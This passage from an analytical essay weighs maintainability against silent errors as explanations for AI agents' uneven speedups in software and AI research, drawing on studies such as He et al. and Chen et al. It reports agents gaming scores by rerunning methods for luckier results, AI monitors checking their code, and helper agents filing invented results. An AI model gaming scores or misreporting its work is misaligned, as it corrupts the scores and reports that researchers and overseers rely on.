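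A shortfall that stays proportionally the same lowers research speed without changing how much each extra point adds. One that shrinks as models improve makes progress look faster for a while. In the example, halving the agent's error rate raised the speedup on delegated experiments by about a third, although nobody wrote code any faster. But even removing errors completely would give a speedup of only 4.3. Cunningham and colleagues describe similar "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that AI is improving reaches a ceiling or another part holds it back.

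They expect AI to help most where checking takes little time and money, as in making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes a lot, as in designing new architectures. Cunningham and Shetty likewise think that agents will find it harder to improve the first and largest stage of training, because learning whether a change works at full scale is slow and expensive. In the formula, such research has a high cost of checking and a high *L*. If half the computing cost of building a model comes from parts that agents can't reliably improve, even eliminating the other half would only double overall efficiency.

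All of this rests on very uncertain numbers. METR (2026), a short note on the paper by two of its authors, calls the estimates "very loose" and a first draft. It identifies the effect of increased capabilities on the speed of algorithmic progress as the least certain link, and both untidy code and silent errors would have their effect there.

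## Measured speedups against what each argument predicts

The speedups calculated so far use made-up inputs. Several groups have measured how much faster people or laboratories work with AI. These measurements can test the two arguments where their predictions differ.

### Where the arguments disagree

If agents' code lacks only maintainability, agents should speed up work on mature software least, because people will edit that code for years. They should speed up research more, because most experiment code is never read again. The speedup in research shouldn't depend on whether a program can score the work or a person has to judge it, since the code is equally short-lived.

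If silent errors cause most of the harm, we would expect agents to help wherever a trustworthy score reveals wrong results, including in mature software with good tests, but to help little where results need judgement. We would also expect people to spend more of their time checking.

| Kind of work | If only maintainability is missing | If silent errors dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Mature software with good tests | Small gain | Moderate or large gain |
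| Research with a trustworthy score | Large gain | Large gain |
| Research that needs judgement | Large gain | Small gain |

Both arguments predict a large speedup in research with a trustworthy score, so results there can't distinguish between them. A small speedup in research that needs judgement would count against the short-lived-code argument, but it wouldn't prove that silent errors were the cause. An agent with flawless code and poor research judgement would produce the same result, so identifying the cause requires examining what went wrong.

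### Mature software

In METR's randomized trial, experienced open-source developers worked 19% more slowly on mature projects when they could use AI tools. That fits the expectation that AI tools help least on mature software. But the tools were from early 2025, and more recent studies have found gains.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that somebody normally reviews before it joins the shared code. The data cover 802 developers, 196,212 pull requests and each developer's monthly use of AI tools.

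The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase came from changes that affected the whole company. When He et al. compared developers only with coworkers in the same month, they estimated a gain of about 1.5 times at the level of AI use in April 2026. Two other methods, which average over the whole period since each developer started using AI, gave gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

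The gain also took time to build up. Pull requests rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and roughly doubled after nine months of use. A short trial would mostly measure the initial 12%, which may partly explain why studies disagree so much.

In repositories created since 2022, adopting AI was associated with 44% more pull requests per developer. In older repositories the increase was 12%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the difference between the two groups was significant. The short-lived-code argument predicts roughly this pattern, but the silent-error argument does not, since old code usually has more tests and more users who would notice a fault.

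But the newer repositories also use more modern technology, so He and colleagues couldn't fully separate the effect of the code's age from that of its languages and tools. Old code can also be hard for an agent because of how people wrote it years ago, which would slow the agent even if everything it added were tidy.

Human review at the company grew more slowly than the amount of code. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026, so the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, and the number without one rose from about 61 to 245.

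The silent-error argument was therefore only partly right about how people would spend their time. People did more checking in total, but they left four times as many changes without a written review. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, and approved about twice as many without comment as before.

When people did review changes labelled as AI-written, the reviews took somewhat more effort. These changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same developer. He et al. found no increase in the number of review rounds. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds than human-written code.

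The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, although so much less scrutiny per change might be expected to let more faults through. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. But people undo or fix a change only after they notice a problem, so neither measure reveals much about errors that go unnoticed. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or new ones.

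The company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new repositories, so the researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound. They also counted only pull requests, which are far from a finished product.

### From code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked later stages of the work. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that carry out tasks on their own.

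| Measure | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Saved changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers therefore made more than twice as many commits per release as before. Similarly, the number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them.

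Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort at the next stage. If both inputs had equal weight, the output of a single stage would be

output = [½ × *A*^(−3) + ½ × *H*^(−3)]^(−1/3)

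Here *A* is the amount of code coming in and *H* is the human effort, and both equal 1 before AI. The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If *H* stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and 2.8 times as much code raises it by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

This can happen even when the code is good, because review time limits even a perfect agent. But people review code partly because they can't tell in advance which changes are faulty, so limited review capacity and poor code aren't entirely separate explanations. Demirer and colleagues expect the limit to depend partly on whether AI tools can write better code that needs less review.

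Releases are an imperfect measure of research results, since most experiments never lead to a release. But a research group would have a similar problem if agents ran three times as many experiments and the same few people had to interpret the results.

### Research with a fixed score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 a research task that removes much of this human work. The agents had to find training methods that reduce a known fault in a small language model, such as agreeing with a user's false belief or obeying a disguised harmful request. For each of ten such faults, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading one another's results and code.

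An agent would propose a method, write the program, train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and send it to a separate program for scoring. For each of three to five benchmarks, the scoring program calculated what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new method had closed. The final score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. The agents never saw the test questions.

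For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop a method, and Chen and colleagues implemented their ideas. The researchers' 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass that idea.

Model use in the study cost about $4 an hour per agent, so running five agents to get that far cost roughly $130, not counting the graphics processors. A researcher's full eight hours cost $1,200.

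This result is impressive, but it doesn't measure how much the agents would speed up research. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents could do so repeatedly. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so noise in the scores would inflate it. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the best score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

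Chen and colleagues therefore used another benchmark, which the agents never knew about. The agents' top-scoring method beat the original model on it for all ten faults. The selected methods also did better in almost all of the open-ended conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The agents produced 1,601 methods, and only a handful were worth keeping, which favours the short-lived-code argument. But the study also suggests that the score mattered more than the code's short life. When the agents tried to improve their score on only one benchmark, the result did not generalize. Their programs were just as disposable in that case, but the weaker score made the apparent gain misleading.

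Making the score trustworthy also took a lot of work. Before a method could run, one AI monitor checked its code for forbidden data, and another compared the code with a description the agent had to write before seeing any results. A later search of the agents' records found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases (2.4%), though it may have missed others. In 26 of the 39, the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. One such rerun reached the top three, but none of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating.

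Human judgement about what to try next did not seem to help. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups reached similar scores. But people had already made the more important decisions when they chose the faults and validated the benchmarks.

In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Two of the three researchers worked at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, and no outside group has repeated the test.

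Chen and colleagues chose tasks with public benchmarks partly because Bowkis and colleagues had warned about undetected errors in alignment research. Chen and colleagues say their results may not carry over to research that is hard to check.

### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on research without a fixed score. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. Because the papers weren't public, the agent couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a "shadow evaluation".

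One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated and controlled by changing its weights. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate because the new data differ from the old, but not when the data change harmlessly.

The agents again used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, money for graphics processors and web access. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. They solved every engineering problem themselves except for one fault in the software that ran them, which people had to fix. Nine of the 11 study collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

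Both papers failed anyway. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the paper on personality traits scored 2 and the paper on the detector scored 1.

If silent errors had caused these failures, one would expect to find wrong calculations behind the papers' claims. Kirgis and colleagues searched the agents' logs and committed code for misrepresented work, and published both reviews. These contain several problems related to code, along with many that are not:

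| Problem | Kind | What it did to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Five reports of wrong or invented results by helper agents | False report | Nothing, because the main agent caught all five |
| A mistake in the statistics that briefly reversed a finding | Error of calculation | Nothing, because the agent noticed it |
| A rival method rewritten from scratch and not compared with the public code | Possible silent error | May have made the agent's own detector look better |
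| Two conflicting descriptions of the same test | Mismatch within the paper | Left the reviewer unsure what produced the results |
| Personality traits measured by counting typical words | Error of design | May have exaggerated the agent's control over the traits |
| Small, hand-picked or artificial data | Poor judgement | Left the main conclusions unsupported |
| A sprawling set of folders | Low maintainability | No reviewer objected to it |

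Of these, the agent's rewrite of a rival method raises the most concern about silent errors. According to its reviewer, the detector paper's only respectable result was that the agent's method beat two established ones on artificial data. If the agent made a mistake when it rewrote one of them, that part of the result could be false even though nothing crashed. The reviewer asked for a comparison with the public code. The agent had raised much the same concern in its own final review but submitted the paper without resolving it.

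The word-counting measure could mislead in a similar way. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait by counting the cheerful words it produced. A model that had only picked up cheerful vocabulary would score well, which is a flaw in the experiment's design rather than its code.

Even so, the reviewers objected mostly to the reasoning. The agent working on the detector tried a few signals from inside the model, and when these failed, it concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". He also thought the detector the agent ended up recommending largely repeated earlier work. Fixing the code would not have answered either objection.

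An error could also have misled the agents much earlier. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small experiments, and never seriously returned to them. If a bug had made a good idea fail, the final paper would not show it. But Nguyen wrote that in his own experience these signals don't work, which is some independent evidence that the detector's failures were real.

Kirgis and colleagues blame poor judgement, lack of creative responses to setbacks and reluctance to start again, among other weaknesses. The agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds and raised many of the points that the human reviewers raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

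Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some members of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which they disclose as a possible bias. But the team repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw most of the same weaknesses. It has not yet tested the strongest models released since.

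### What laboratories report about themselves

A laboratory does both kinds of research, as well as other work. The best-known figure in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is an eightfold increase in code per engineer, which the company measured itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. Anthropic calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that stay slow limit the overall speedup.

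According to the news site gentic.news, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff in March 2026 how much more they produced with its model Mythos Preview, and the median answer was about four times as much. Amdahl's law gives a rough check on this. If coding made up a share *f* of their work and became eight times as fast while everything else stayed the same, the overall speedup would be

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/8)

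For the overall speedup to be 4, coding would have to make up about 86% of the work (*f*). If it made up half, the speedup would be 1.8. Either Claude also speeds up a lot of the other work, or the staff meant something other than getting valid results four times as fast, or their estimate is too high. The two figures also cover slightly different periods.

Anthropic has some evidence that Claude helps with other work. According to a summary by gentic.news, the company's best model chose a better next step than the human researcher in 64% of cases in April 2026, up from 51% five months earlier. Its success rate on the hardest open-ended tasks reached 76% in May. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that a language model judged success on those tasks. In their study, the agents' AI reviewers mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that experts rejected outright, so a model's judgement can be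 too generous.

OpenAI has made a similar claim. Kirgis and colleagues recount that the company said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. OpenAI did not mention this in its 81-page technical document about GPT-5.6.

None of these figures counts valid research results, so they can't show whether silent errors reduce the gains. A laboratory could get better evidence by counting the findings per researcher that still hold in a larger run, and comparing that count before and after it adopted agents. It would have to adjust for changes in computing power, since more computing power lets researchers test more ideas with or without agents.

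### Scoring the predictions

| Prediction | Argument | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, long-lived code gains less | Short-lived code | 12% against 44% at one company | Right, but the cause is uncertain |
| Research gains as much without a fixed score as with one | Short-lived code | Success on ten faults; two papers rejected | Probably wrong |
| Gains depend on a trustworthy score | Silent errors | The same studies; no lasting gain from a single benchmark | Probably right |
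| Hidden errors explain weak results in open-ended research | Silent errors | Few known code errors; many errors of judgement | Not supported so far |
| People move their time into checking | Silent errors | More written reviews in total, but for a smaller share of changes | Partly right |

The silent-error argument better predicts where agents speed up research. The contrast between research with and without a fixed score is also more convincing because both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain it. But the studies compared agents with very different human standards. Chen and colleagues used ideas that people developed in a day and could not revise, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper good enough for a top conference. The agents might look much less impressive on a fixed score if the people they were compared with had also had two days to improve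 their methods.

The argument explains the agents' failures less well. In the shadow evaluations, poor research judgement is enough to explain the rejections without silent errors. Poor judgement also fits the result that Chen and colleagues got with human ideas. An agent with a reliable score can try 150 methods and keep the best, so it doesn't need to be good at predicting which idea is promising. Without a score, it has to judge for itself whether an experiment was fair and whether to give up.

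The short-lived-code argument is better supported if it is limited to the claim that untidy research code does little harm. The agents' disorganized folders didn't stop them from finishing hundreds of experiments, and neither reviewer gave untidiness as a reason for rejection. But it does not follow that research will speed up as fast as test scores suggest.

A lack of computing power can't explain the rejected papers. The two main runs ended with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When Nguyen considered whether more experiments on real data would raise his score, he wrote "nothing here to be honest". The successful agents needed only half an hour on one processor per attempt. We can learn little from either study about ideas that researchers can test only by training a large model, where computing power may well be the tighter limit.

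Limited review capacity best explains the results for ordinary software. It fits the way gains shrink between commits and releases, the unreviewed changes at the company with the doubling target, and the constraint Anthropic reports. It hardly mattered in the shadow evaluations, because each paper had an expert willing to read it closely.

How much these findings matter for forecasts depends on how much AI research can be scored reliably. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading laboratories is open-ended and how much consists of improving a well-specified measure. If most of it consists of improving such a measure, two rejected conference papers are weak evidence about how fast the laboratories will progress.
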